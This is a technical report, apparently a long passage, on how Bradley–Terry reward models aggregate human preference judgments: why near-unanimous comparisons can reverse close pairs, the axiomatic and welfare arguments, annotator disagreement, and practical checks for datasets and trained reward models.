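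That last stretch matters a great deal. If 96% of people had preferred the corrected draft to the plain one instead of 99%, there would have been no reversal. Three people in a hundred, answering a question on which almost everyone agrees, decide the order of two other responses. (Label smoothing and target caps both act on this stretch.)

The evidence for the wrong order is also weak. Forcing the close pair to tie would lower the total log-likelihood of the 220 judgments by only 0.12.

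### How many judgments the close pair needs

The reversal disappears if people judge the close pair often enough. At the threshold its fitted gap is zero, so θ₁ = 2θ₂ and the model predicts an even split. If the close pair has k times as many judgments as each of the others, the conditions at the optimum become

σ(θ₁) = 0.99 − 0.05k

σ(θ₂) = 0.80 + 0.10k

The log-odds of the first number must be twice the log-odds of the second, which happens at k ≈ 0.45. So if each of the other pairs has 100 judgments, about 45 on the close pair are enough. With 100 judgments on every pair, the gap is −0.10, which has the right sign.

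These equations depend on k and the close pair's distance from an even split only through their product. The fit reverses the pair when that product is below about 0.023. With equal numbers of judgments, it therefore reverses a 48–52 split but not a 45–55 split.

Least squares does not always prevent reversals. If 55% of people had preferred the corrected draft to the one with two examples, with everything else unchanged, maximum likelihood would give the close pair a gap of +0.51, which has the correct sign, while least squares would reverse the pair with a gap of −0.03. Both methods use the strong comparisons to estimate how many examples a spelling correction is worth, and neither scale guarantees the right answer.

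### Could real people have these preferences?

A hundred people can produce all three win rates in the example, even if each person ranks responses by a linear reward of their own. Ge and colleagues make this assumption, which is a strong one in the model's favour.

| People | Own coefficients | Corrected over plain | One example over plain | Corrected over two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | (3, 2) | yes | yes | no |
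| 25 | (3, 1) | yes | yes | yes |
| 20 | (1, −1) | yes | no | yes |
| 1 | (−1, 1) | no | yes | no |
| Total in favour | | 99 | 80 | 45 |

The features describe each of these people perfectly, but problems arise when a single set of coefficients has to represent them all.

If these hundred people judged all six pairs of responses, the majorities would rank the draft with two examples first, followed by the corrected draft, the draft with one example and the plain draft. The coefficients (3, 2) produce that order. But maximum likelihood gives (3.02, 1.26), and the corrected draft's lead over the draft with two examples rises to 0.50. Judging every pair equally often makes the reversal worse, mainly because 99 of the 100 people also prefer the corrected draft to the draft with one example, which adds a second near-unanimous comparison in favour of spelling.

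This clearly violates pairwise majority consistency. It also weakens the case against the log-odds scale, because least squares now reverses the pair too, with a gap of +0.09.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

A close comparison is not the only possible victim. Ge and colleagues' theorem that convex losses can break both axioms rests on an example in which a linear reward model reverses a pair on which everyone agrees. The theorem puts two conditions on the loss, as a function of the rejected response's lead in reward:

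- The loss can fall below its value at zero, so that ranking a pair correctly is worth something.
- The loss is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex.

The logistic loss and the squared loss meet both conditions. The first condition rules out losses that are smallest at zero, for which a reward of zero for every response is already optimal.

The construction starts with three responses, A at (2, 1), B at (1, 1) and C at (0, 0). A majority of people rank them A, B, C and the rest rank them C, B, A. If the majority is two thirds, the Bradley–Terry fit gives θ = (0.47, 0). People prefer A to B exactly as often as they prefer B to C, so the fitted rewards are evenly spaced. A and B differ only in the first feature, while B and C differ by the same amount in the first feature and also differ in the second, so the spacing can be even only if the second feature's coefficient is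 zero.

Next, each response gets a near-copy. A′ and B′ have slightly less of the first feature than A and B, by an amount ε. C′ also has ε less of the first feature than C, but it has δε more of the second. Everyone prefers C′ to C. The fitted gap between them is

reward of C′ − reward of C = ε(δθ₂ − θ₁)

When ε is small, the copies hardly affect the fit, so θ₁ stays near 0.47 and θ₂ stays near zero. The gap is then negative, so C gets a higher reward than C′ even though every voter prefers C′. The fit also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the model could have produced the majority's ranking.

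The published proof has a small mistake. It takes δ to be below 1 and gives the majority the coefficients (1, 1), but people with those coefficients would prefer C to C′. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the proof contains an incorrect value of θ and that the theorem holds once it is corrected. One valid correction is (1, t) with t > 1/δ. For the Bradley–Terry loss, we can also keep (1, 1) and set δ = 2, because θ₂ is close to zero anyway.

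With δ = 2 and ε = 0.01, C′ is at (−0.01, 0.02). If every pair has the same number of judgments, the fitted gap between C′ and C is about −0.004, even though all the judgments favour C′.

This reversal has little to do with the log-odds scale, since it also happens under the hinge loss, which has no penalty once the lead reaches 1. The reversed pair, C and C′, is the unanimous one, with an infinite target. Its gradient weight is about one half, the largest in the dataset, but its feature difference has a length of only 0.022, compared with 2.24 for A and C, so its gradient is tiny. It would need about seven times as many judgments as each of the other pairs to be ranked correctly, and more if C′ were even closer to C.

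Near-unanimity alone therefore does not give a comparison much influence. In the spelling example, the near-unanimous comparison dominates because its feature difference is also large enough. When two responses differ by one small but important detail, their comparison may have no effect even if everyone agrees which is better.

A negative gap of 0.004 would change a language model's behaviour very little by itself, but it has the wrong sign, so any further training on this reward pushes the model slightly in a direction that everyone dislikes.

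The linear features do not cause the failure either, because Ge and colleagues construct another rule that satisfies both axioms with the same features, as long as each person's own ranking is linear. The rule fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that some set of coefficients can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and chooses the one that wins the most pairwise majorities.

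Nasipuri and colleagues provide some evidence from real judgments, using a dataset in which each member of a five-person group ranks four statements written by a language model. They fit linear rewards on 768 features to samples of 500 groups. The Bradley–Terry fit reverses 2.2% of the unanimous pairs and 22.7% of the pairs with a non-unanimous majority. Their own method, which directly penalises a linear reward for failing to rank a pair correctly by a set margin, reverses 0.4% and 1.7% respectively on the same features.

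Most of the reversals were therefore avoidable, at least on the pairs used for fitting. The experiment does not show how many of them resulted from near-unanimous comparisons. With five people per group, a pair can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which is too coarse to distinguish 99% agreement from 80%.

### Disagreement limits the coefficients

Everyone agrees that C′ is better than C, so why does the fit reverse this pair instead of raising the second coefficient until C′ scores higher?

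Hollender and Kraiczy explain this through the size of the coefficients. Suppose first that only one person gives judgments, and that they follow a linear reward. Some set of coefficients then ranks every pair correctly, and scaling those coefficients up always improves the fit. The coefficients can therefore grow without limit, and so can the gap for every pair.

When two people disagree about a pair with reward gap g, the total loss contains both ln(1 + e^(−g)) and ln(1 + e^g). For a large gap, whether positive or negative, one of these terms grows roughly in proportion to the gap's size. Large gaps on disputed pairs therefore add a lot to the loss, and if the disputed pairs cover enough directions, they limit the coefficients in every direction. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this limit to a budget. Pairs with long feature differences, or in directions that come up often, have more influence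 on how the fit allocates it.

They show the effect of limiting the length of the coefficients with an example of one person and three responses. Suppose this person has coefficients (0.5, 1), and the responses are a at (1, 0), b at (0, 0) and c at (−0.01, 0.01). The person ranks them a, c, b. If the fitted coefficients must have length 1, the best ones are almost exactly (1, 0), which puts b above c. This is because two of the three comparisons involve a, and a large gap on those improves the fit far more than the tiny gap between c and b. Here a limit imposed by hand causes the reversal, without any disagreement. In Ge and colleagues' example, the disagreement over A, B and C imposes a similar limit.

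This also explains why the counterexample needs more than three responses. With two features and three responses that do not lie on a line, a linear reward can give the responses any rewards, just as separate scores can. The Bradley–Terry fit is then Pareto optimal if people judge every pair and a finite optimum exists. Hollender and Kraiczy show that Pareto optimality can fail with four responses.

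### More flexible models and more even data

Replacing a linear reward with a more flexible model may not preserve unanimous preferences, because polynomial rewards can fail too. Hollender and Kraiczy's counterexample for degree d has d(d + 1) + 2 responses, or 4 for a linear reward, 8 for a quadratic and 112 for degree 10. Two thirds of the voters care only about the first feature and one third only about the second.

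Hollender and Kraiczy first put two of the responses at the same point and work out the rewards that would fit best if every location could have its own. They then place the remaining responses so that the simple reward −x − y is the only polynomial of degree d that produces exactly those values, which means that the model's extra flexibility cannot improve the fit. Finally, they move one of the two coinciding responses slightly, so that it has more of both features. All the voters now prefer it to the other, but the fitted polynomial has barely changed and still gives a lower reward to more of either feature.

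They prove a similar result for a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given a suitable limit on the size of its parameters. They conjecture that deeper networks and transformers can also fail.

Flexibility can still help despite these results. In the theorem, the polynomial's degree is fixed first, and the responses are then chosen so that this degree fails. For a given set of distinct responses, a polynomial of high enough degree can give each one its own score, which restores Pareto optimality when people judge every pair equally often. The counterexamples need more responses as the model becomes more flexible, and those responses must be arranged in a very specific way. The theorem does not show whether real responses come close to such an arrangement.

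Changing the data works better. Hollender and Kraiczy guarantee Pareto optimality when feature differences are evenly spread and equal in length. Their guarantee holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and any other differentiable loss that is convex, never decreasing, bounded below, and rising at zero.

The proof uses symmetry. When the data cover all directions evenly, a person's total loss depends only on the length of the fitted coefficients and the angle between them and the person's own coefficients. For a fixed length, a smaller angle always means a smaller loss. If the fit got a unanimous pair wrong, we could turn the fitted coefficients towards that pair's feature difference, without changing their length, and reduce their angle to every person's coefficients. That would lower everyone's loss, so the original fit could not have been optimal.

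This argument requires the feature differences to have equal lengths, and it can fail if their tips trace out even a slight ellipse instead of a circle. Developers can easily equalize the lengths by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. Covering the directions evenly is harder. It may require giving some comparisons more weight or collecting new ones, and with thousands of features no dataset will come close to covering every direction.

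Even perfect data do not guarantee pairwise majority consistency. Suppose 51% of people care only about the first feature and 49% only about the second. Whenever the two groups disagree about a pair, pairwise majority consistency requires the model to rank the pair as the 51% do. The model can do this for every such pair only if it gives the second feature zero weight. The fitted coefficients instead give the two features nearly equal weight, which reverses the majority's preference on almost half of the disputed pairs.

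Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. If two people in a hundred changed their minds, pairwise majority consistency would require the model to ignore the first feature instead of the second. In many applications, a compromise between the two groups may be preferable.

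## Deciding whether a reversal is an error

Whether a reversal is an error depends on whether the reward should predict people's choices, estimate how much a response benefits them on average, or record what most of them prefer. These aims do not all give the same answer for the spelling-and-examples pair, where the fit ranks a draft with corrected spelling above a draft with two examples, although 55% of people prefer the one with examples.

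### The statistical case for the likelihood

Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the Bradley–Terry model is true and the features can express the true rewards, the fit with unlimited data recovers the true win rate of essentially every pair that people compare. In that case, any reversal is a sampling error and disappears as the data grow.

With little data, the fit can be a better guide to the population's preference than the sample majority. If 55% of the population prefers the first response, a sample of 20 people will show a majority for the second about a quarter of the time. Maximum likelihood also uses comparisons of other pairs that share the same features, and it weights all this evidence efficiently. A fit that reverses an 11-to-9 majority may therefore be correcting a sampling error.

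The spelling example can be read that way. The other two pairs imply that 86% of people should prefer the corrected draft to the one with two examples, and only nine of the 20 did. But the estimated value of correct spelling depends on a single dissenter in 100. A likelihood-ratio test of the two-feature model against an exact fit to every pair gives a p-value of roughly 0.06, so someone who had only these 220 judgments could reasonably keep the model. The reversal also makes little difference to accuracy, since the fitted ranking agrees with 188 of the 220 judgments and the best possible ranking agrees with 190.

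If 99%, 80% and 45% are the true population rates, however, the two-feature model is false and more data will not help. The fit converges to the closest model in Kullback–Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. Pukdee and colleagues tested this on two synthetic sets of preferences that have the same closest Bradley–Terry model, though only one set follows it exactly. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted rewards were near the same target in both cases, but the predicted win rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the model was true and 6.6 when it was false.

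The closest model therefore depends on which pairs the developers collected, so collecting more judgments on the close pair can remove the spelling reversal even if people's preferences stay the same.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a starker example, which assumes unlimited data from a true Bradley–Terry model. Three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, but the fitted model has only one parameter, α, and must give them rewards of α, −α and 0. If people compare all the pairs equally often, α is negative and the model ranks the best response first. If they compare the first and third responses more than about 3.6 times as often as either of the other pairs, α is positive and the model ranks the best response last.

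Better features would solve that problem. They would also solve the spelling case as long as people judge only its three pairs, because a separate feature for the second example would let the model match all three win rates. But the hundred people who could produce these rates also prefer the draft with two examples to the plain draft by 80 to 20, and no feature can remove the conflict this creates.

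Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure such conflicts by adding up the log-odds around a triangle of responses. Scores can fit the log-odds exactly only if the sum is zero. For the corrected draft, the plain draft and the draft with two examples, it is 4.60 − 1.39 + 0.20 = 3.41. The sizes of the majorities therefore conflict, even though their directions are consistent. If the hundred people judged all six pairs, the corrected draft would have a Borda score of 0.81 and the draft with two examples 0.72, so even a model with a separate score for every response would reverse the pair.

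Pukdee and colleagues note that the Bradley–Terry model suits data in which the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are independent of each other, and that it becomes doubtful when someone has made the preferred response by editing the rejected one. This concern applies when the preferred response is the rejected draft with its spelling corrected.

A low loss does not rule out errors either. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) consider models that must give nearly equal scores to some near-identical responses. They argue that neural networks are such models. On such a pair, a model that scores every response zero has almost the lowest loss any such model can achieve, yet it has not learned which response is better.

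### The welfare case for large gaps

One can defend the log-odds scale without believing the model is true. A high win rate may indicate a large benefit, in which case it should get more weight in the fit than a bare majority.

A majority can favour an option that makes people worse off on average. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of people gain 1 from an option and the other 30% lose a larger amount. If the loss is 3, about 53% of choices favour the option, but the average effect is a loss of 0.2. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to this pair alone would also score the option higher, because on a single pair the fit always follows the majority. It can improve on majorities only by using information from other pairs.

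Win rates carry information about benefit only if each person's choices are noisier when they care less. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β sets how reliably people choose. With β = 4.60, a person picks a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 in 99% of comparisons, but picks a response with utility 0.1 over one with utility 0 in only 61%. A 99% win rate is then possible only if everyone gains the maximum amount. If this model fits the spelling example, almost everyone benefits greatly from the correction, and the reversal is easy to defend.

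Even under this assumption, win rates do not determine average utility, because the logistic curve flattens at large utility differences. Suppose that 19% of people value response a at 1 and b at 0, and the other 81% value b at 0.1 and a at 0. With β = 4.60, their choices split almost evenly, although a's average utility is 2.3 times b's.

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

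(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many responses. This is about 2.34 for β = 4.60. The Bradley–Terry fit with separate scores can do worse, though never worse than the square of this number, about 5.5. For large β, its distortion is at least roughly β.

Those figures assume that training can move the language model all the way to the highest-scoring response. When training can move the model only a limited distance, the distortion of standard RLHF can grow exponentially in β. If developers don't choose the two responses in a pair independently, the distortion has no upper bound.

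The proof of the exponential result relies on a reversal much like the ones in this report. One version, with β = 4.60, has three responses, a, b and c. For 95% of people, c has utility 1, a has 0.22 and b has 0. For the other 5%, b has utility 1 and the others have 0. Both a and b lose to c about 95% of the time, but b loses slightly less often. When a and b are compared directly, 70% of choices favour a, and a's average utility is four times b's. The fit still puts b above a if people compare a and b with c more than 45 times as often as with each other. This error does little harm if the language model can produce c, but it matters when c is so rare in the model's output that training can only shift probability between a and b.

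Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that does not use rewards, looks for a distribution of responses that no other permitted distribution beats on average in pairwise choices. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the optimal 2.34 with or without the limit on training, regardless of how developers sample the pairs. So the welfare argument gives some support to using the size of win rates, but much less to using a Bradley–Terry fit to do so.

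Aouad and colleagues also find that when utilities are linear in the features and feature differences follow a normal distribution, the fitted coefficients point in the same direction as a weighted average of people's own coefficients. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, so people who choose with near certainty get the least weight. Near-unanimous comparisons strongly affect the fit because many people agree on them, but one person's strong preference still counts only once.

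### Agreement and intensity

People can agree almost perfectly about something that hardly matters to them. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, contrast a response that fixes an obvious spelling error with one that replaces dangerous medical advice. Each would beat the uncorrected response nearly 100% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

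The welfare defence of the spelling reversal faces a serious objection. People choose reliably when a difference is easy to see, and spelling mistakes are. A wrong dose may be hard to notice, so a correct dose could easily beat it less often than correct spelling beats a typo.

The scale of the noise can also differ between people. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes a variant of the model that multiplies reward gaps by a different factor for each annotator, while the standard model uses one factor for everyone. If annotators also have their own utilities, their choices reveal only the product of this factor and the utility gap. A careful annotator with a mild preference can then look the same as a careless one with a strong preference.

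The spelling example shows how much depends on whether a reversal is an error. Each of the hundred people ranks the responses by a linear reward, and the table gives the corrected draft's lead under those rewards over the draft containing two examples.

| People | Lead of the corrected draft |
|---|---|
| 54 | −1 |
| 25 | +1 |
| 20 | +3 |
| 1 | −3 |

The average is +0.28, so if these numbers measure benefit, the corrected draft is better and the reversal is right. Doubling the coefficients of the 54 people in the first row changes none of their rankings or comparisons, but it lowers the average to −0.26, which makes the reversal wrong. If people always choose according to their rankings, no analysis of the comparisons can distinguish these two populations.

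Whitfill and Slocum prove a general version of this for two language models that are each better on a different prompt. They propose asking people how much they would pay for an improvement, and collected over 25,000 such answers from five annotators. In 401 small trials, training on these amounts selected the annotator's preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on choices alone. The payments were hypothetical, but the method at least elicits intensity directly. Response times might also help. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that under a simple condition on these times, choices reveal preferences without assumptions about the noise distribution.

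### Noise and disagreement

A win rate also doesn't show whether people disagree with each other or are individually unsure. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases from a third, in which people have no preference and guess. All three populations below choose the corrected draft 45% of the time.

| Population | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees |
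|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses it 45% of the time | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| 45% always choose it and 55% never do | 49.5% | 0% |
| 90% guess and 10% prefer the examples | 49.5% | 45% |

Asking the same person twice can reveal lasting disagreement, and offering a "no preference" option can reveal guessing. Repeating the question works only if the second answer is independent of the first, which it won't be if people remember what they said. At a 99% win rate, at most 2% of answers can be guesses, if people without a preference guess evenly. The win rate measures how many people prefer the correction, but not how strongly they prefer it.

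Repeated questions can recover average utility if we assume that noise reflects intensity. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) assumes Bradley–Terry choices with a known noise level shared by everyone. The number of repeats needed per person and task then grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between two of the items. Most projects don't have even a few repeats. An early Chatbot Arena dataset, for example, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three per user.

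### The case for majorities

Following the majority requires no assumptions about how noise relates to benefit. Minimizing the logistic loss also leads to the majority's choice if nothing else constrains the model. Wills and colleagues show that a predictor free to treat every pair separately, without scores, would side with every majority.

Welfare is another argument for siding with the majority. Aouad and colleagues prove that if people's utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average, the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility. In simulations that did not impose symmetry, using artificial users modelled on real people, rankings from a loss based on the direction of choices differed from average utility on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for the standard loss.

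When people choose without noise, the majority prefers the response with the positive median lead, while the response with the positive mean lead has the higher average utility. In the spelling example, the corrected draft's median lead is −1 but its mean lead is +0.28, because the 20 people who dislike examples care more about this pair than the 54 who want them. The reversal is plainly an error by the majority standard, since the coefficients (3, 2) agree with every majority among the hundred people, but it may not be an error by average utility.

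Majority consistency also does not apply when the majorities form a loop, or when they form a ranking that no set of coefficients can produce. Ge and colleagues give an example of the second case. A reversal in such data may result from using one score per response.

### What to find out first

Reversing a preference that everyone in the population shares is an error by any of these standards, because the response they all prefer is also better on average. For other reversals, a practitioner should first check whether the model could have matched the majority preferences. If it could, they should then find out why people disagree.

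- If people often change their own answers, the disagreement is mostly noise. More judgments will show which response the population favours, and a reversal that persists points to a missing feature or an unsuitable model.
- If people repeat their own answers but differ from one another, the developer has to choose a standard. Under majority rule the reversal is an error. Under average utility, the verdict requires evidence of intensity, such as willingness to pay. Training separate models for different groups may avoid the choice.
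- If many people report no preference, the reversal probably matters little, and a clearer question may be worth more than additional votes.

Saravanan and colleagues tested a similar rule on simulated data. With forced choices alone, its decisions were close to chance. It identified all three situations reliably only when the data included both repeated answers and a "no preference" option.

Public datasets rarely contain this information. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), PRISM has only one participant per conversation, and HelpSteer2 publishes combined scores without identifying the annotators. MultiPref has four judgments on each of its 10,461 pairs, two from crowdworkers and two from experts. Four judgments are enough to show that people disagree but too few to measure a 55–45 split on any one pair.

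## Checking a dataset and a trained reward model

The examples so far started from known win rates. A developer usually has only a file of labels and a trained network, and has to find out whether near-unanimous comparisons are determining how the model ranks the responses in close ones. Of the five checks that help with this, those that take the least work come first, because their results can make the later ones unnecessary.

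### Look for repeated judgments

The first check is whether several people judged the same pair. *Whose Gold?* examined four datasets and could use only two, MultiPref and the human judgments from MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref's annotators came from a pool of 227 people and could mark a pair as a tie. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) obtained vote shares from MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. *Whose Gold?* had rejected HelpSteer2 because it found only combined scores, so it is worth searching outside a dataset's main files for individual judgments.

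Agreement in MultiPref is low. Its two experts gave different labels (first response, second response or tie) on 50.1% of pairs. The experts agreed with each other, and the two crowdworkers did too, on 2,885 of the 10,461 pairs. The two groups' labels matched on 76.4% of these, so all four people gave the same label on about 21% of the dataset. The error rates that Nasipuri and colleagues publish imply that about a quarter of the pairs are unanimous in the Machine Deliberation data, the five-person rankings described earlier.

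How close a vote looks also depends on who the annotators are. On 9.2% of those 2,885 pairs, both experts preferred one response and both crowdworkers preferred the other. The pooled vote is 2–2, which looks like a close comparison, but a project that hired only experts would record a unanimous one. In MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of the 246 comparable items.

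Four votes reveal little about the population's win rate.

| True win rate | Chance that all four agree | Chance of a 2–2 split |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 13% | 37% |
| 70% | 25% | 26% |
| 80% | 41% | 15% |
| 90% | 66% | 5% |
| 99% | 96% | 0.1% |

A 4–0 vote is weak evidence of 99% agreement. Even twenty votes will be unanimous 12% of the time when the true agreement rate is 90%.

Reading some of the disputed pairs also helps. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories and found that most disagreements came from sources such as underspecified tasks and response style. Many responses share stylistic features, so a model with the wrong coefficient for style can reverse many close comparisons.

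### Estimate win rates from single labels

If each pair has only one label, the developer can estimate a win rate only across similar pairs. The simplest way is to pick a property, such as having a citation, and count how often the response with that property wins. With 100 labels, an estimated win rate of 55% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish it from an even split. With 400 labels, the standard error is 2.5 points.

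Groups can also mix different kinds of pairs. A group containing equal numbers of the medical questions and joke requests from the earlier citation example would have a win rate of 72%, which is wrong for both. Splitting the group by topic solves this but leaves fewer labels in each part.

The other approach is to predict the win rates with a second model. The developer divides the data into, say, five parts, trains on four, predicts the fifth, and repeats until every pair has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on that pair. Among pairs with a predicted win rate near 90%, about 90% of the labels should agree with the prediction. The second model should be a different type of model from the reward model under test, or it may make the same reversals. One option is a model that takes both responses as input and outputs a probability without scoring them separately.

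*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses an existing reward model to score both responses in every pair of several preference datasets. It counts how often the chosen response scores higher and plots the gaps between the two scores. In HelpSteer the gaps cluster around zero, which suggests that many of its pairs are closely matched. But the reward model learned from other people's preferences, so small gaps don't prove that HelpSteer's annotators disagreed.

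Prompting a language model to act as the judge has similar problems. *Whose Gold?* tested three such judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Swapping the order of the responses reversed the judges' preferences on 24% to 45% of pairs, so a developer should at least average the results from both orders.

### Compute each band's share of the gradient

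Once the developer has win rates or estimates of them, they can sort the pairs into bands by agreement and measure how much each band contributes to the gradient for the coefficients. A pair's contribution has size n|p − σ(g)| times the length of its feature difference. For the last layer of a neural reward model, calculating this requires only the two rewards and the two representations, so it takes little compute to repeat at several points during training.

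The result depends on whether opposite labels cancel before we add the contributions. Suppose four bands have equal numbers of judgments and feature differences of equal length.

| Win rate | Share at the start, after cancelling | Share at the start, label by label | Share once predictions match win rates, label by label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 4% | 25% | 44% |
| 70% | 18% | 25% | 38% |
| 90% | 35% | 25% | 16% |
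| 99% | 43% | 25% | 2% |

At the start of training, every label has a gradient weight of one half. Opposite labels for the same pair mostly cancel in the 55% band but hardly cancel in the 99% band, so the near-unanimous pairs supply 43% of the net pull. Once the model predicts every win rate correctly, the net pull is zero in every band. Individual labels still move the coefficients back and forth, with an average weight of 2p(1 − p), and nearly half of that movement comes from the 55% band.

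To see where training is heading, a developer should use the cancelled version, because the label-by-label version also measures noise. There seem to be no published measurements of either for a large reward model.

### What changes when the model can fit every label

The last column of the table assumes that the predictions converge to the true win rates. A flexible model trained on one label per pair may never reach them, because it can learn to rank every training pair as labeled.

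When each item has its own score, a finite fit exists exactly when, for every division of the items into two groups, some item in the first group has beaten some item in the second. Bong and Rinaldo describe this condition, which goes back to Zermelo and to Ford (1957). Single-label preference data usually fail it, because a response that appears once and wins is undefeated.

With shared features, the fitted coefficients grow without bound if the labels are separable, meaning that some choice of coefficients ranks every pair as labeled. A linear model with d features can usually separate random labels on up to about 2d pairs. A linear model on a fixed representation of 4,096 numbers could therefore fit about 8,000 random labels, and a network that also trains its representation can fit many more.

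With separable labels, training keeps scaling the coefficients up, and the pairs with the smallest gaps end up supplying nearly all the gradient. A correctly ranked label with gap m has gradient weight σ(−m), which shrinks roughly as e^(−m). A label with a gap of 2 therefore has 355 times the weight of one with a gap of 8. After the coefficients double, the gaps are 4 and 16 and the ratio is about 160,000. If a linear model trains by gradient descent for long enough, its coefficient vector approaches the direction that maximizes the smallest gap relative to the vector's length.

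Suppose 100 different pairs each have one label, and 99 of the labels favour the response with a citation. The pair with the dissenting label also has a unique quirk, which the model can use as a second feature to memorise that label. The dissenting label starts with 1% of the total gradient weight, and its share rises to about half as the citation coefficient nears 4.60. The model then learns the quirk, and the reward gaps for both kinds of pair grow together. The dissenting label's share levels off at 40%, which is 66 times the weight of each of the other labels.

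Near-unanimous comparisons therefore dominate early in training, and in models that cannot separate the labels. Late in training, a model that can separate them gets most of its gradient from dissenting labels and from pairs of responses it can hardly tell apart. Its training data also has no reversed labels left, so the developer must look for reversals in new pairs.

How far a real model goes along this path depends on its training. Xie and colleagues train their reward models for one epoch, so each model sees each pair only once and has little opportunity to memorise labels. Keeping repeated judgments as vote shares also helps. A pair with 99 votes against 1 has a finite target margin of 4.60, and even a very flexible model cannot separate its conflicting labels.

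### Distant pairs are not always near-unanimous

Xie and colleagues provide the best measurements of which pairs dominate training, but they sort pairs by the distance between the two responses' representations. The gradient depends on both this distance and the prediction error, so they isolated the effect of distance by grouping pairs with nearly the same reward gap, and hence nearly the same error. Within each group, the gradient rose steadily with distance.

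They then compared the four categories of RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Reasoning pairs, many of which contrast correct code with code that has a small bug, had the smallest average gradient and the smallest distances between responses. The responses in Safety and Chat pairs were much further apart.

NormBT, their inverse-distance weighting, multiplies each pair's loss by

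running average distance / this pair's distance

The running average tracks the overall scale of the representations as it drifts during training. The weight uses the distance between last-layer representations because computing the full gradient for each pair would take a lot of compute. The two measures have a correlation of 0.93 in gemma-2b-it. In Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation starts at 0.68 and rises to 0.93 after some training.

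Xie and colleagues trained both models on 80,000 pairs from each of two datasets. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

| Model and training data | Average, Bradley–Terry | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, Bradley–Terry | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it, Unified-Feedback | 72.25 | 73.57 | 75.41 | 80.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Unified-Feedback | 75.24 | 76.96 | 71.70 | 76.93 |
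| gemma-2b-it, Skywork | 78.63 | 80.12 | 77.46 | 80.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 80.31 | 81.48 | 67.05 | 74.60 |

(The published average of 75.24 looks like a slip. The four category scores behind it average 74.70, which would make the gain slightly larger.)

Most of the improvement is in Reasoning, as the explanation predicts, but Llama trained on Skywork lost 2.2 points on Chat and 1.1 on Safety, where NormBT reduces the weight of many pairs. In a repeat with five random seeds and 40,000 pairs, the average gain was 1.46 points (±0.61) overall and 5.16 (±2.13) in Reasoning. NormBT also scored higher on average than label smoothing and two margin methods, and the responses it selected from large samples scored higher on a separate reward model.

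The running average was essential, since without it gemma's overall average fell to 67.78, well below ordinary Bradley–Terry. Simply limiting large gradients raised gemma's Reasoning score to 77.96, a gain about half as large as NormBT's, but raised its overall average by only 0.44 points.

These experiments show that distant pairs dominate, but Xie and colleagues never measured win rates, and distant pairs need not be near-unanimous. People may split evenly over two very different essays, while almost every programmer would prefer working code to the same code with a bug. If so, many Reasoning pairs are near-unanimous comparisons that receive too little weight, whereas the usual complaint is that such comparisons receive too much. A gradient audit therefore has to record agreement and distance separately. Xie and colleagues also warn that, in noisy data, NormBT may amplify meaningless differences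 between near-duplicates.

### Test close pairs separately

A reward model can reverse many close pairs and lose little overall accuracy. Suppose half of the test pairs have a win rate of 99%, the other half have 55%, and each pair has one label. A perfect ranking agrees with 77% of the labels. A model that ranks every near-unanimous pair correctly but reverses every close one agrees with 72%, so most developers would think it was only slightly weaker.

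Measuring accuracy within the 55% band solves part of this problem, but it takes a lot of data because the score can only range from 45%, if the model reverses every pair, to 55%, if it reverses none. Estimating the share of reversed pairs to within 10 percentage points takes about 10,000 judgments.

With only a few votes per pair, the sample majority is an unreliable label for scoring the model on close pairs. If a pair's true win rate is 55% and four votes split 3–1 or 4–0, the majority favours the less popular response 38% of the time. A pair can also look close by luck, so the votes used to decide which pairs are close should be separate from those used to score the model.

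Bradley–Terry scores are relative, but the gap between two scores predicts a win rate, and a developer can test whether those predictions are calibrated. They are calibrated if, for example, responses given a 70% chance of winning win 70% of the time. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the scores as uncalibrated as well as relative.

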